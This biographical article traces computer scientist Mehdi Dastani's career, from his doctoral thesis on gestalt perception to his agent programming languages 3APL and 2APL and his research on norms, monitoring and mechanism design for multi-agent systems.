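# Mehdi Dastani: career from doctoral research to professor of intelligent systems at Utrecht University

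## Studies in Amsterdam and a doctorate on visual perception, 1985 to 1998

Mehdi Dastani is a computer scientist and professor at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, where he chairs the Intelligent Systems group. He studies how to program software that makes its own decisions, and how to keep it within rules when many such programs share one environment. Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. M.M. (Mehdi) Dastani* lists knowledge, desires, norms, responsibility and emotions among the concepts that his computer models reason about. He came to these questions through philosophy and the psychology of vision, and built his reputation on logic-based methods while much of artificial intelligence was turning to learning from data.

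Four terms recur throughout Dastani's work. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach goals. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and so have to coordinate, compete or communicate. In Utrecht University's *We were seen as programmers rather than proper researchers*, Dastani gives the example of a railway, where a single system can control a single train, but trains that share rails and run late need systems that exchange messages and coordinate how to proceed. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an agent decides what to do by reasoning about what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to do. A norm is an explicit obligation or prohibition on agents' behaviour, often with a deadline and a sanction for violation. For example, a norm might require a train to clear a shared stretch of track by 9:05,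 with a fine for its operator if it doesn't.

### Two master's degrees and a false start with neural networks

Dastani, who is from Fasa, Iran, left the country abruptly as a high-school student during the war with Iraq and came to the Netherlands in 1985. Computers were just beginning to enter daily life. In *Integrated learning and reasoning in intelligent systems*, a December 2024 interview on ict-research.nl, he recalls that the prospect of automating tasks drew him to the computer science programme at the University of Amsterdam. The programme had a special track in artificial intelligence, with electives in robotics, logic, image analysis and expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules). The track soon led him to ask what intelligence is and whether a computer can think, and he took a second master's degree, in philosophy, to pursue these questions. According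 to Utrecht University, he received the computer science degree in August 1991 and the philosophy degree in August 1992.

Dastani wrote a master's thesis on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Hardly anyone else in Amsterdam was working on them in the early 1990s. "I was something of a maverick really, nobody believed in it", he told Utrecht University. He had no data and no powerful computers, and could link a few dozen artificial neurons at best. So he moved to logical methods, which most of the field already used. That seems a fair judgement given the machines of the time, though he has since admitted that he sometimes dreams about what might have come of taking the networks seriously.

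### The doctorate

For his doctoral research Dastani took a position in Amsterdam's computational linguistics department, which clearly influenced his work on vision. His thesis, *Languages of Perception*, treats seeing much as a linguist treats a sentence, as something to parse. He defended it on 9 December 1998. One supervisor was Remko Scha of the Faculty of Humanities, whom Dastani credits with a key role in developing the thesis's ideas. The other, Peter van Emde Boas, advised on the mathematics. The co-supervisor, Bipin Indurkhya, worked on analogy at the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology and did much of his supervising by e-mail. Dastani's entry in the University of Amsterdam's academic register, *M.M. Dastani, 1964*, lists the degree under humanities.

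The subject comes from Gestalt psychology. People could divide any picture into parts in many ways, but they usually see only one. Where two squares overlap, for instance, they see two squares, although the same lines could also form two L-shapes. Psychologists call the perceived organisation a gestalt. In 1923 Max Wertheimer proposed laws for it, including that people group elements that lie close together and elements that look alike. The laws can conflict, and no fixed ranking determines which one prevails. People may group one row of dots by similarity and another, with different spacing, by closeness. In 1935 Kurt Koffka replaced these laws with a single principle, that people see the simplest or most regular structure, but he gave no way to measure simplicity.

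In 1971 the psychologist Emanuel Leeuwenberg introduced a measure of how simple a description is, which he later refined with Peter van der Helm. Their structural information theory holds that people see a pattern in the way that has the simplest description. The patterns are strings of symbols, and a description may use three operations: iteration (aaa is three times a), symmetry (abba is ab and its mirror image) and alternation (in abacad, a recurs between other letters). A description's "information load" is the number of letters left in it, plus one for every group of several letters treated as a single unit. A block that is merely repeated counts only for its letters.

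The string abab has a load of 2 when described as "twice ab" and a load of 3 when described as a followed by the symmetrical bab. The first load is lower, so the theory predicts that people see ab repeated. The string abcddcab is symmetrical only if ab is kept together as a unit, which gives four letters plus one unit, a load of 5. For ababba, two descriptions tie at 4 ("twice ab, then ba" and "ab, then the symmetrical abba"), so the string is ambiguous under the theory. According to Dastani, two decades of experiments by Leeuwenberg and his co-workers had largely confirmed such predictions.

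### What the theory could not describe

Dastani objected to how the theory converted pictures into strings. To apply it to a line drawing, someone has to trace the lines from a starting point and write down a symbol for each length and angle. Many drawings can be traced in several ways, and different tracings give different strings. Dastani's example is a figure that people see as a triangle and a straight line. The theory can recover those two shapes from the string produced by one tracing but not from the string produced by another. Leeuwenberg's school chose the tracing by hand, so the theory did not cover a step that could determine its result. The method was reliable only for drawings whose lines neither break nor cross.

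The theory also could not group a square and a circle that share a texture, as people do, because it counted two elements as equal only if they matched in everything except position. It ignored closeness too. Dastani describes eight circles spaced so that people see three pairs and two single circles, although four pairs would be the simpler description, with a complexity of 1 rather than 2. This seems to me the most damaging of his cases, because the simplicity principle itself gives the wrong answer, and a better code for pictures would not fix that.

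Dastani began his repair by rewriting Leeuwenberg's code for strings as an algebra. Its objects are patterns, its operators build patterns from other patterns, and a gestalt is an expression such as "symmetry of ab", which evaluates to abba. Different expressions can evaluate to the same string, so one pattern can have several gestalts. He also admitted relations such as "next letter of the alphabet", so abc counts as regular because it can be produced by starting at a and stepping forward twice. Van der Helm and Leeuwenberg had excluded such relations as belonging to cognition rather than perception. Dastani rejected such a strict separation, and in 2024 he still said that the interplay between the two fascinated him most.

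Dastani designed a new language for two-dimensional pictures, VREG (short for "Visual REGularity"), which needs no tracing. It represents each element of a picture as a list of attribute values, such as position, shape, colour and texture. A group of elements is regular if some transformation (a shift, a rotation, a reflection, a change of colour) generates the whole group from a part of it. One picture in the thesis has three arrows in a row and an oval. Each arrow is the previous one moved two units to the right, so a single expression can describe the row as one arrow repeated with that shift to make three. A second expression joins the row to the oval, completing the picture's description.

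The parsing starts from an unstructured set of elements and replaces them with expressions, applying one rule after another until a single expression remains. It follows every reasonable route, and the resulting expression with the lowest load is the predicted gestalt. To account for closeness, Dastani first runs a standard clustering method that merges the nearest elements step by step. He then applies the rules within each cluster before combining clusters, which prevents them from building a regularity out of stray members of different clusters.

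Dastani describes the computing time for parsing as exponential in the size of the input. One reason is that the iteration rule can apply to any ordered sequence of two or more elements, and *n* elements yield *n*!/(*n* − *m*)! sequences of length *m*. Summed over all lengths from 2 to *n*, that makes 60 sequences for four elements and 9,864,090 for ten, before the program tries any transformations on them. Factorials grow even faster than exponentials, so "exponential" is, if anything, an understatement. For strings, Van der Helm and Leeuwenberg had published an algorithm in 1986 whose running time grows only polynomially. Clustering reduces the computing time, because it then depends on the size of the largest cluster rather than the whole picture.

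In another chapter, Dastani uses the model to design charts and maps. He argues that a picture represents data effectively when the structure people perceive in it matches the structure of the data. For example, people see different saturations of blue as ordered, so these can represent a relation such as "older than". A careless layout may suggest relations that the data do not contain.

### How an analogy changes what people see

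The thesis covers patterns in context as well as alone. Its test case for context is the proportional analogy, a puzzle of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Dastani's introductory example is "abccba is to ppqrpp as abccccba is to ppqrqrpp".

On its own, abccba looks like abc and its mirror image cba. This description is very cheap, with a load of 2: one for the starting letter a and one for the step to the next letter. But it does not carry over to ppqrpp. Cut in the same place, that string gives ppq and rpp, and rpp is not the mirror image of ppq. The best description of ppqrpp has pp on either side of a central qr, at a load of 4. To match it, the reader has to divide abccba into ab, cc and ba, which also costs 4. The analogy thus makes people give up the simplest description for one with twice the load, and with that division all four strings line up:

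| Part | abccba | ppqrpp | abccccba | ppqrqrpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | ab | pp | ab | pp |
| Centre | cc | qr | cc, twice | qr, twice |
| Right side (left side mirrored) | ba | pp | ba | pp |

The mapping sends ab to pp and cc to qr, and leaves the operations, symmetry and "twice", unchanged. It turns the third string into the fourth.

To solve such puzzles when the fourth string is missing, Dastani's procedure lists the possible descriptions of the three given strings and tries combinations in order of total load, lowest first, until a mapping works. In "ababab is to cdcdab as ababef is to what?", the description of ababab with the lowest load is "three times ab", but it produces no working mapping. The procedure then uses "twice ab, then ab". "Twice ab" can become "twice cd" while the ending stays the same, so the answer is cdcdef.

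Dastani compared his model with two earlier programs. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, from the early 1960s, divides its figures into parts before it looks for an analogy, so it has trouble when all the figures are ambiguous. Copycat, by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, builds descriptions and mappings together. Dastani acknowledged that it takes full account of context but objected that many of its features lacked a formal specification. He also claimed less for his own model, which aims to reproduce the input and output of human perception, and did not assert that people use algebra mentally.

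### Reception and later use

Dastani called the model "a very stylized caricature of the actual phenomena." He had run no experiments to test it and relied instead on his own intuitions about clear cases, as linguists often do. The load measure for the new language still needed testing. He also conceded that he did not know whether VREG could deal adequately with line drawings, the domain in which he had criticized Leeuwenberg.

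Dastani later returned to line drawings with his former supervisor. In *Languages for Gestalts of line patterns*, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, Dastani and Scha (2003) again discussed an existing model of gestalt perception and the language such a model needs. By then Dastani was already working on software agents in Utrecht.

Its clearest influence is on a program that solves picture puzzles from intelligence tests. In *Solving Geometric Proportional Analogies with the Analogy Model HDTP*, Schwering, Gust and colleagues write that the 2003 article's way of computing a figure's structure and the effect of context described in a 2001 paper by Dastani and Indurkhya "strongly influence our work". Their program, Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection, likewise regroups a figure when the first grouping yields no good analogy, though it uses logic where Dastani used algebra.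 Their experiments with people provide some of the evidence that the thesis lacked, but the results are mixed. On one puzzle, 35% of participants gave one answer, 31% another and 17% a third, and each answer corresponded to a different grouping of the same figures. This supports Dastani's view that grouping and analogy depend on each other, but it fits less well with a theory that looks for one preferred description. Schwering and colleagues also remark that complexity measures like that of Dastani and Scha came from computational rather than psychological ideas.

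Later work also tested models of analogy on letter strings. *Neural Logic Analogy Learning* (2022) describes a 2017 model that solves letter-string analogies by compressing the strings with structural information theory. *Analogical proportions* (2020) presents a simpler algebraic account of such puzzles. It lists the many concepts required by the model by Dastani and his co-authors, and challenges readers to find a case with words in which this "heavy machinery" can express more than the simpler account.

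## From perception to software agents: Amsterdam and Utrecht, 1999 to 2011

After his doctorate, Dastani moved from studying how people see to studying how programs decide. Utrecht University lists a postdoctoral post at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam from 1999 to 2001, a second at Utrecht from 2001 to 2002, and an assistant professorship there from 2002 to 2011. His thesis dealt with pictures that allow several descriptions, of which people see one. His first work on agents addressed a similar problem, in which a program's beliefs, duties and wishes support several courses of action but it can follow only one. In both cases he wanted to use a formal ordering to select one of the alternatives.

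### Agents with obligations

At the Vrije Universiteit, Dastani worked with Leendert (Leon) van der Torre, Jan Broersen, Joris Hulstijn and Zisheng Huang on BOID, an agent design whose name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gave two reasons for adding obligations to the BDI model. First, agents that deal with others need to represent duties and social commitments. Second, an autonomous agent may break a rule, for instance because it wants something else more, so the rule has to appear explicitly in its reasoning. The second reason answers the objection that programmers can simply write software that always follows the rules.

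The paper lists fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each combination of the four components. Someone who wants both to smoke and to be healthy has a conflict between two desires. Someone who plans to visit her mother-in-law and finds that the car has broken down has a conflict between an intention and a belief.

Each component holds rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*". The agent starts from its observations and adds conclusions one at a time. A rule applies if the agent has accepted *a* and has not accepted the opposite of *b*. Each rule has a number, and when several rules apply, the agent uses the one with the lowest number. An early conclusion therefore blocks any later one that contradicts it. After each new obligation, intention or desire, the agent returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences. It stops when no rule adds anything new.

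The four components can be ranked in 24 ways. The paper keeps only the six rankings that put beliefs first, because the others permit wishful thinking. For example, an agent may want a long vacation but believe that it can't get time off and that a vacation requires time off. If its desires come first, it concludes that it will take the vacation and that it has no time off. Under the six remaining rankings, an agent is "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if the order is reversed. It is "simple-minded", or stable, if its earlier intentions come before both.

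The paper's most detailed example is about a conference trip. The agent intends to go and believes that a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. If it goes, it is obliged to limit its spending, so the expensive flight means it should stay in a cheap hotel, but it would like a better one. The table shows two stable agents, one social and one selfish, whose initials give their rankings.

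| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: the flight is expensive | Belief: the flight is expensive |
| 2 | Intention: attend the conference | Intention: attend the conference |
| 3 | Obligation: limit spending | Desire: stay in a better hotel |
| 4 | Belief: the hotel must be cheap | No further belief follows |
| Outcome | Cheap hotel; the desire no longer applies | Better hotel |

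(The printed code pairs the hotels with the wrong flights, but the example's wording and its stated result both fit the version here.)

In the paper, the selfish agent's reasoning ends when it chooses the better hotel. But by the paper's own definition, the obligation to limit spending should still apply, because no rule states that an expensive flight and a better hotel together exceed the limit. The agent would then accept the limit and break it. A ranking can settle only conflicts that follow from the programmer's rules. It also ignores how important individual rules are, so in a social agent even a trivial obligation outranks the strongest desire. Broersen and colleagues mentioned attaching gains and losses to individual rules, but left that for later research.

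They did deal with a subtler difficulty, in an example from Frank Dignum and others. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he can't do both. If he decides to let Bob down, he must tell him. That duty arises only after Al decides, yet it should influence his decision, because he could lose his reputation if he let Bob down without warning. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions before a further component selects one. The researchers suggested six ways of selecting, including a random choice, and conceded that all had drawbacks. They tried out the design in a prototype written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

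Dastani continued the collaboration after he moved to Utrecht. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) sorted agents by how they resolve such conflicts when they form goals. *Programming BOID-Plan Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) built the same components into an abstract programming language. A successor to the design, presented in *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), also makes explicit why an agent adopts a future goal.

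### John-Jules Meyer's group and 3APL

Dastani joined Utrecht's Faculty of Science in 2001 as a researcher in the Intelligent Systems group of John-Jules Meyer, a Dutch pioneer of AI who wanted to build intelligent systems from logical models. Dastani told Utrecht University that they hoped a programmer would need to state only what a system knew and what it had to achieve, and the system would work out how to achieve it. Few people outside the group regarded this as fundamental research. "The university saw us mainly as service providers", he recalled, people who could help other disciplines with their programming. Utrecht already had the first undergraduate programme in cognitive artificial intelligence in the Netherlands when he arrived, but it belonged to Humanities, where people cared mostly about the philosophical issues, and he did not teach on it.

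Meyer was already one of the four designers of 3APL (pronounced "triple-A-P-L"), an agent programming language, meaning one whose basic elements are beliefs, goals and plans. Hindriks, De Boer and colleagues had published it in 1999 in *Agent Programming in 3APL*. Such a language is intended partly to make software easier to check. Theorists described agents in logics of belief and desire, but programmers then wrote them in ordinary languages, where no part of the program could be identified as a belief. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Meyer wrote in a 2005 book chapter, *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in 3APL*, that this makes it hard to verify that a program meets its specification.

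The first version of 3APL had beliefs, plans and rules for revising plans, but no goals that described a state the agent tries to reach. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues presented a goal-directed version in *A Programming Language for Cognitive Agents* (2004). The 2005 chapter describes a language with goals, rules that generate plans from them, messages between agents and a shared environment. A 3APL agent keeps its beliefs as a small Prolog program, for example that block *c* is on block *a* and that a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Its goals are lists of facts that it tries to make true.

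Dastani and others also extended the part of 3APL that lets a programmer control how an agent deliberates. A programmer could write one loop for normal conditions, in which the agent plans for new goals, and another for emergencies, in which it makes emergency plans and carries them out at once.

Birna van Riemsdijk, a co-author of both publications, was the first doctoral student on Dastani's list. She started in 2002 and defended her thesis, *Cognitive Agent Programming: A Semantic Approach*, in 2006.

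### 2APL

Of Dastani's work in this period, 2APL ("A Practical Agent Programming Language") is the most clearly his own. Dastani and Meyer (2007) first described it briefly in a workshop paper, *A Practical Agent Programming Language*. Dastani (2008) then defined it fully in *2APL*, a journal article he wrote alone. The article gives the grammar, the exact meaning of each construct and a comparison with rival languages. In it, Dastani thanks Meyer for many discussions about the design. A team developed the software, and Dastani announced the open-source version on the team's behalf in a mailing-list message, *2APL: Open Source Release* (2010).

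A 2APL program has two levels. One file lists the agents, for instance one explorer and three carriers, and the environments each may act in. Each agent also has its own program, with beliefs, goals, plans, actions that update beliefs, and rules. In the article's running example, an agent moves around a grid, clearing trash and collecting gold. It believes that it is at (1,1), that there is trash at (2,5) and (6,8), and that the grid is clean when no trash is left. One of its goals is to have five pieces of gold and a clean grid at the same time. As soon as an agent believes it has reached a goal, it drops the goal.

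There are three kinds of rule, which Dastani, in *Syntax and Operational Semantics of 2APL*, a set of slides, summarises by what goes in and what comes out:

- Planning rules turn goals into plans. If the agent wants a clean grid and believes that there is trash somewhere, it adopts a plan to go there and remove it.
- Procedural rules turn events into plans. If the environment or another agent reports gold and the agent is not carrying any, it adopts a plan to fetch the gold and take it to the depot. These rules also work like procedures in ordinary programming, spelling out a step such as "get and store gold".
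- Repair rules turn failed plans into new ones. If a plan begins with two steps east and fails, the agent can go one step north, two east and one south, then continue with the rest of the plan.

The agent applies these rules in a fixed cycle. At the start of each cycle it looks at its goals, and the planning rule produces a plan to go to (2,5) and remove the trash. The rule can't produce another plan for the same goal until this one is finished, so the agent leaves the trash at (6,8) for later. Next the agent carries out the first action of every plan it holds. A programmer can mark a plan as indivisible, as Dastani does with this one, so that the agent completes it without mixing in actions from other plans.

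After acting, the agent processes events from the environment, then failures of its own plans, then messages from other agents. Suppose the environment reports gold at (4,4). If the agent is not already carrying gold, the procedural rule adds a plan to fetch it, which the agent can start in the next turn. Otherwise, the report stays in the agent's memory until the rule can apply. The agent also keeps a failed plan that no rule can repair and tries it again next turn, when circumstances may have changed. If a whole turn passes with nothing to do, the agent sleeps until an event or a message arrives.

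Dastani argued that explicit goals make agents more robust. An event disappears once the agent has chosen a plan for it, but a goal remains if the plan fails, so the agent can try another. Goals in 2APL are also logical formulas, so the agent can work out that cleaning the grid contributes to its larger goal of having five pieces of gold and a clean grid. In Jack and Jadex, two Java-based rivals, goals had no logical meaning, so agents could not draw such conclusions. Jason, another rival, had no direct way to state such a goal, although programmers could imitate one with a pattern of plans.

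Dastani also limited plan revision in 2APL to plans that have failed, whereas a 3APL rule could revise any plan. He saw no sense in changing a plan that the agent could still carry out. That is debatable, because when a much shorter route appears, a sensible traveller would take it even if the original is still open.

A larger limitation is that the programmer has to write the plans. A 2APL agent chooses among them, fills in details such as positions, and repairs them using rules the programmer also supplies. It doesn't create new sequences of actions from its knowledge, so the language only partly fulfilled the hope that a system would work out for itself how to reach a goal. KGP, a rival model based on logic programming, included planning, but Dastani noted that its designers had not discussed how much computation this required.

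By 2008 he and his colleagues had used 2APL in courses, for simulated auctions and negotiations, and to control a robot called iCat, but he wrote that a real evaluation had to come from other researchers and more sophisticated applications. In the same article he announced plans to add norms to the language, a subject he pursued with other colleagues from 2008.

### Emotions as a guide to decisions

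With Meyer and the doctoral student Bas Steunebrink, Dastani also developed a formal model of emotions. *A Formal Model of Emotions* starts from a well-known psychological model and expresses the conditions that trigger an emotion in a logic for specifying agents, and the emotion's intensity in quantities. The three wanted emotions to help an agent decide, because a robot with limited time, like a person, can't examine every option. In *A Logic of Emotions for Intelligent Agents* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2007), emotions serve as rules of thumb that narrow an agent's options. Steunebrink's doctoral thesis, *The logical structure of emotions* (2010), cites growing evidence that emotions help people by directing their attention to what is important and cutting off unpromising lines of reasoning. A later article by Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2012) gives another reason for using emotions,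 which is that they make robots more believable to the people who use them. Both reasons mattered in a project on companion robots that Utrecht University describes, in which a robot might entertain elderly people and also raise the alarm if it detected something unusual. The case for believability seems more secure, because evidence that emotions help people decide doesn't show that they would help a robot more than simpler ways of discarding options that its designers could build in.

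### Building a community

Dastani had been helping to bring together researchers who might evaluate such languages since 2003, when the first workshop on Programming Multi-Agent Systems (ProMAS) took place. Utrecht University lists him as a co-organiser of the series until 2007 and again in 2012. He also co-edited proceedings, including those of the 2005 meeting in Utrecht, *Programming Multi-Agent Systems* (Bordini, Dastani and Seghrouchni, 2006). Two seminars on the same subject followed in 2006 and 2008 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

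From 2005 to 2008 he co-organised the Multi-Agent Programming Contest. Its tasks changed over the years, as the subtitle of a 2010 article listed in the csauthors.net bibliography *Mehdi Dastani* suggests, "From gold collecting to herding cows". Utrecht entered with 2APL while Dastani was developing the language, and three of his doctoral students wrote a paper on that entry with a fourth author. The contest thus gave his group a public test of its own language, but not an independent one in the sense he had asked for.

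He was also local chair of the European Agent Systems Summer School in 2005 and its general chair from 2006 to 2010. From 2005 to 2011, he co-organised tutorials on multi-agent programming at the school and at the field's main conference.

### What held the ideas back

Interest in multi-agent systems grew steadily in these years, but Dastani later judged that the work had remained mostly abstract. He told Utrecht University that there was too little data and computing power for systems that reason and learn, "so we couldn't show what was actually possible." This explanation is convincing for learning, which needs both, but less complete for logic. In the same interview, he also said that a logical model can't keep absorbing new rules that create exceptions to older ones. More data or faster computers would not by themselves remove this obstacle.

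Meyer's group responded by experimenting with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience, at a time when few others used it. Around 2010, more powerful programs and large collections of data became available. Researchers in other disciplines then needed AI to analyse their data, and the university began to see AI as more than a programming service.

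## Norms for software agents: work with Alechina, Logan and others, 2008 to 2019

From 2008 on, much of Dastani's work dealt with how to keep software agents within acceptable bounds when they come from different makers and share one system, as self-driving cars from several manufacturers might share a road. A programmer controls a 2APL agent by writing its plans, but whoever runs a shared system can't inspect or rewrite the agents' programs, and each agent pursues its own goals.

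His answer combines norm-aware agents with an organisation, which is software that monitors what agents do and sanctions violations of its norms. A norm-aware agent can represent those norms and decide whether to comply, based on its goals and the sanctions. Dastani developed the organisation with Meyer, Davide Grossi and Nick Tinnemeier, a doctoral student in Utrecht from 2006 to 2010. He developed the agents with Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, two computer scientists at the University of Nottingham. Their first paper on norm-aware agents appeared in 2012, the year Dastani became an associate professor.

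### Gates and fines

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (2008), by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presented a small programming language for the organisation. Its example is a railway station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform. A gate makes violations impossible but takes away the agents' choice. A fine leaves them the choice but works only if the system can detect violations. Of two earlier platforms for such systems, AMELI could only prevent violations, while S-MOISE+ allowed them but had no built-in response. The new language offers both gates and fines.

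A program in this language keeps two kinds of fact. Brute facts describe the environment, for instance that a passenger is on the platform without a ticket. Institutional facts describe how the norms classify that situation, such as a violation. "Counts-as" rules derive institutional facts from brute ones, and sanction rules turn a violation into a new brute fact, such as a €10 fine.

When a passenger walks onto the platform without a ticket, the system updates the brute facts, derives a violation and adds the fine. If the passenger then tries to board the train, the system blocks the action because it would produce a state the rules never permit. Once the passenger buys a ticket, boarding becomes possible. The violation also disappears, because the system derives the institutional facts again after every action, but the fine remains.

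None of this requires knowing how the passenger's program works, but Dastani and his co-authors assumed that the organisation can observe every action and determines what each action does to the environment. That suits a simulation or an online market, which the organisation itself runs, but at a real station somebody would still have to build the gate. The organisation also applies sanctions automatically, without police officers. The researchers defended this by saying that they wanted to specify computer systems, not to imitate human institutions.

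Someone must also write the norms as exact conditions, and work on software for checking compliance with laws and contracts shows how much that involves. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) share the view that a system should let violations occur, detect them and respond. One of their reasons is that people interpret the same legal norm differently, so no design can prevent every violation. In the station program, everyone already agrees on what counts as having a ticket. With eFLINT, legal experts are meant to record their interpretation in a companion language, FLINT, before software experts make it executable.

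### Agents that can decide to break a rule

The organisation's language did not require agents to reason about norms. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a modified version of 2APL that lets them do so. The organisation sends an agent an obligation that specifies a state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction. For example, a conference reviewer must return a review before the authors receive their decisions, or be blacklisted.

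The agent adopts the obligation as a goal with a deadline and ranks it by how important it is to avoid the sanction. It ranks prohibitions the same way. The agent gives no weight to compliance itself, so a norm with a trivial sanction ranks low.

The programmer supplies a single ranking of goals and sanctions. This ranking can make the agent "social" or "selfish", as in BOID, but it can also interleave obligations with goals, so an agent that usually complies can still put a strong desire above a trivial obligation.

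To choose its plans, the agent goes through the candidates from the most to the least important. Each plan has a known duration. Some plans must run one at a time, in order of deadline, while others can run alongside them. The agent keeps a plan if it can finish it by its deadline and still finish the plans it has already kept by theirs. It also drops any plan that would break a prohibition more important than the plan's goal.

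The table applies this procedure to the paper's example of a busy reviewer, with invented times. It is 9:00, and all three tasks need undivided attention.

| Task, most important first | Time needed | Deadline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 3 hours | 12:00 | 9:00 to 12:00 |
| Review for a major conference | 3 hours | 17:00 | 12:00 to 15:00 |
| Review for a workshop | 3 hours | 16:00 | Dropped |

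The workshop review is due before the conference review, so it would have to come first. The conference review would then end at 18:00, an hour late. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the damage to its reputation.

One important goal outweighs any number of lesser ones in this ranking, so the agent would let down fifty workshops for the sake of one conference. Alechina and colleagues defended the ranking by pointing to computing time. Finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for all large cases, whereas the time their procedure takes grows only with the square of the number of plans.

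The drawback is that the agent may not choose the best set of plans. If three plans are equally important and the first clashes with both of the others, the agent may keep the first and drop the other two, which it could have carried out together. The researchers also proved that prohibitions with real-time deadlines, such as a ban that expires at 9:00, would make the agent's decision intractable, so N-2APL does not allow them.

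In 2013 Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, including Dastani and Logan, connected N-2APL to 2OPL, the group's language for organisations. A shared store holds the state of the environment and the norms and sanctions in force. To their knowledge, the combined system was the first working framework of its kind in which agents deliberate about whether to conform. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, still uses N-2APL as a point of comparison, and describes N-2APL's focus as finding a rational schedule when an agent can't achieve all its goals and respect all its norms. The paper's own requirements include weighing the consequences of a violation and the extra actions that compliance takes.

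Alechina and Logan were still at Nottingham in 2015 and later moved to Utrecht. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) lists both at Utrecht, and Logan also at the University of Aberdeen. The research portal of the Open Universiteit, a Dutch distance-learning university, lists *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012) as work from outside the institution, which suggests that one of the paper's authors has since joined its staff. That is probably Alechina, given Logan's post in Aberdeen.

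### What the monitor can't detect

An agent that complies only to avoid sanctions will also consider how likely it is to be caught. For example, if a driver gains 10 by speeding, a fine of 15 is a deterrent when the system detects every violation. If it detects only half, the expected fine falls to 7.5 and the driver speeds. A fine of 25 restores the deterrent, because the expected fine is then 12.5.

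Raising the fine works only if each violation has some chance of being detected. If a camera can't tell 60 mph from 70 mph, no fine will stop a driver from doing 70 where the limit is 60. Better equipment may be too expensive or impossible, so in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (2014), Alechina, Dastani and Logan proposed replacing the ideal norm with one that the existing equipment can monitor perfectly.

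They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state of the system. It cannot distinguish two courses of events if the answers are the same throughout. The monitor reports a violation only if every course of events it cannot distinguish from the actual one breaks the norm, so it never reports a driver who might have obeyed the norm. It reports compliance only if they all obey the norm. Otherwise it returns "undefined".

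In their example the limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera detects only speeds above 70. It can establish that a car going 80 broke the limit, but it returns "undefined" for cars going 60 or 70. If the norm instead prohibited driving faster than 70, the camera could detect every violation. The researchers' algorithm automatically constructs such substitute norms, which miss as few violations of the ideal norm as possible.

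They argued that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are really in force, and that designers need to know whether the enforceable norm is close enough to the one they wanted. But an agent that knows the enforceable norm can also exploit it. Another of their examples is a university that requires lecturers to return feedback on time. Software can't easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who only wants to avoid a reminder could enter any text of that length. The algorithm minimises the violations that the monitor misses, but doesn't account for those that the enforceable norm encourages.

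Norm enforcement also faces practical obstacles other than observation. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (2015), Alechina, Bulling and colleagues pointed out that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice. They studied enforcement by a system that can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Norms as changes to a game

The speeding driver considers only the fine, but the effect of a norm is harder to predict when agents also respond to one another. Dastani studied this with Nils Bulling, who worked at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany and later at Delft. They borrowed from mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011) set out the approach, and a 46-page journal article, *Norm-based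 mechanism design* (2016), developed it further.

They treat the environment as a game in which the agents' combined actions lead from one state to another. Norms change the game by adding facts such as fines to its states, and by allowing or blocking moves between states. Each agent has an ordered list of conditions about how events unfold, and receives the payoff attached to the first one that comes true. The designer specifies the desired behaviour for every combination of preferences the agents might have. The norms succeed if that behaviour results whenever the agents play an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

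In the 2011 paper's example, two agents each show heads or tails. If the coins differ, the system enters a state the designer wants to avoid. The payoffs under one of the paper's preference profiles are as follows.

| Coins shown | Payoffs without norms | Payoffs with norms |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 each | 0 each |
| Different | 1 each | −1 each |

Without norms, the equilibria are the two cases in which the coins differ, so self-interested agents end up in the unwanted state. The norms make those combinations impossible, and the model assigns −1 to strategies that attempt them. The equilibria are then the cases in which the coins match. A fine can also work, but only if it changes something the agents have preferences about. Bulling and Dastani's €50 parking fine would not deter a driver who cares only about where the car is.

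With this method, the designer doesn't need to know the agents' programs, but must list their possible preferences and assume that they will reach an equilibrium. The 2011 definition also has a gap. It requires good behaviour in every equilibrium, so any norms under which no equilibrium exists satisfy it.

Checking whether norms succeed has high computational complexity, which the abstract of *Norm-based mechanism design* describes as in line with results for related problems. The method is therefore not unusually demanding, but it could still be impractical for a large system. The article also presents an executable language for specifying such environments, with and without norms.

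Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, two of whom were at Utrecht, have since generalised the idea of changing the game. Their paper *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) presents a logic with three basic changes to a system: altering a fact in a state, redirecting a move and adding a state. They use it to express both normative updates and mechanism design. Given a description of the system and a proposed change, a computer can check the result in polynomial time, which is fast for the field.

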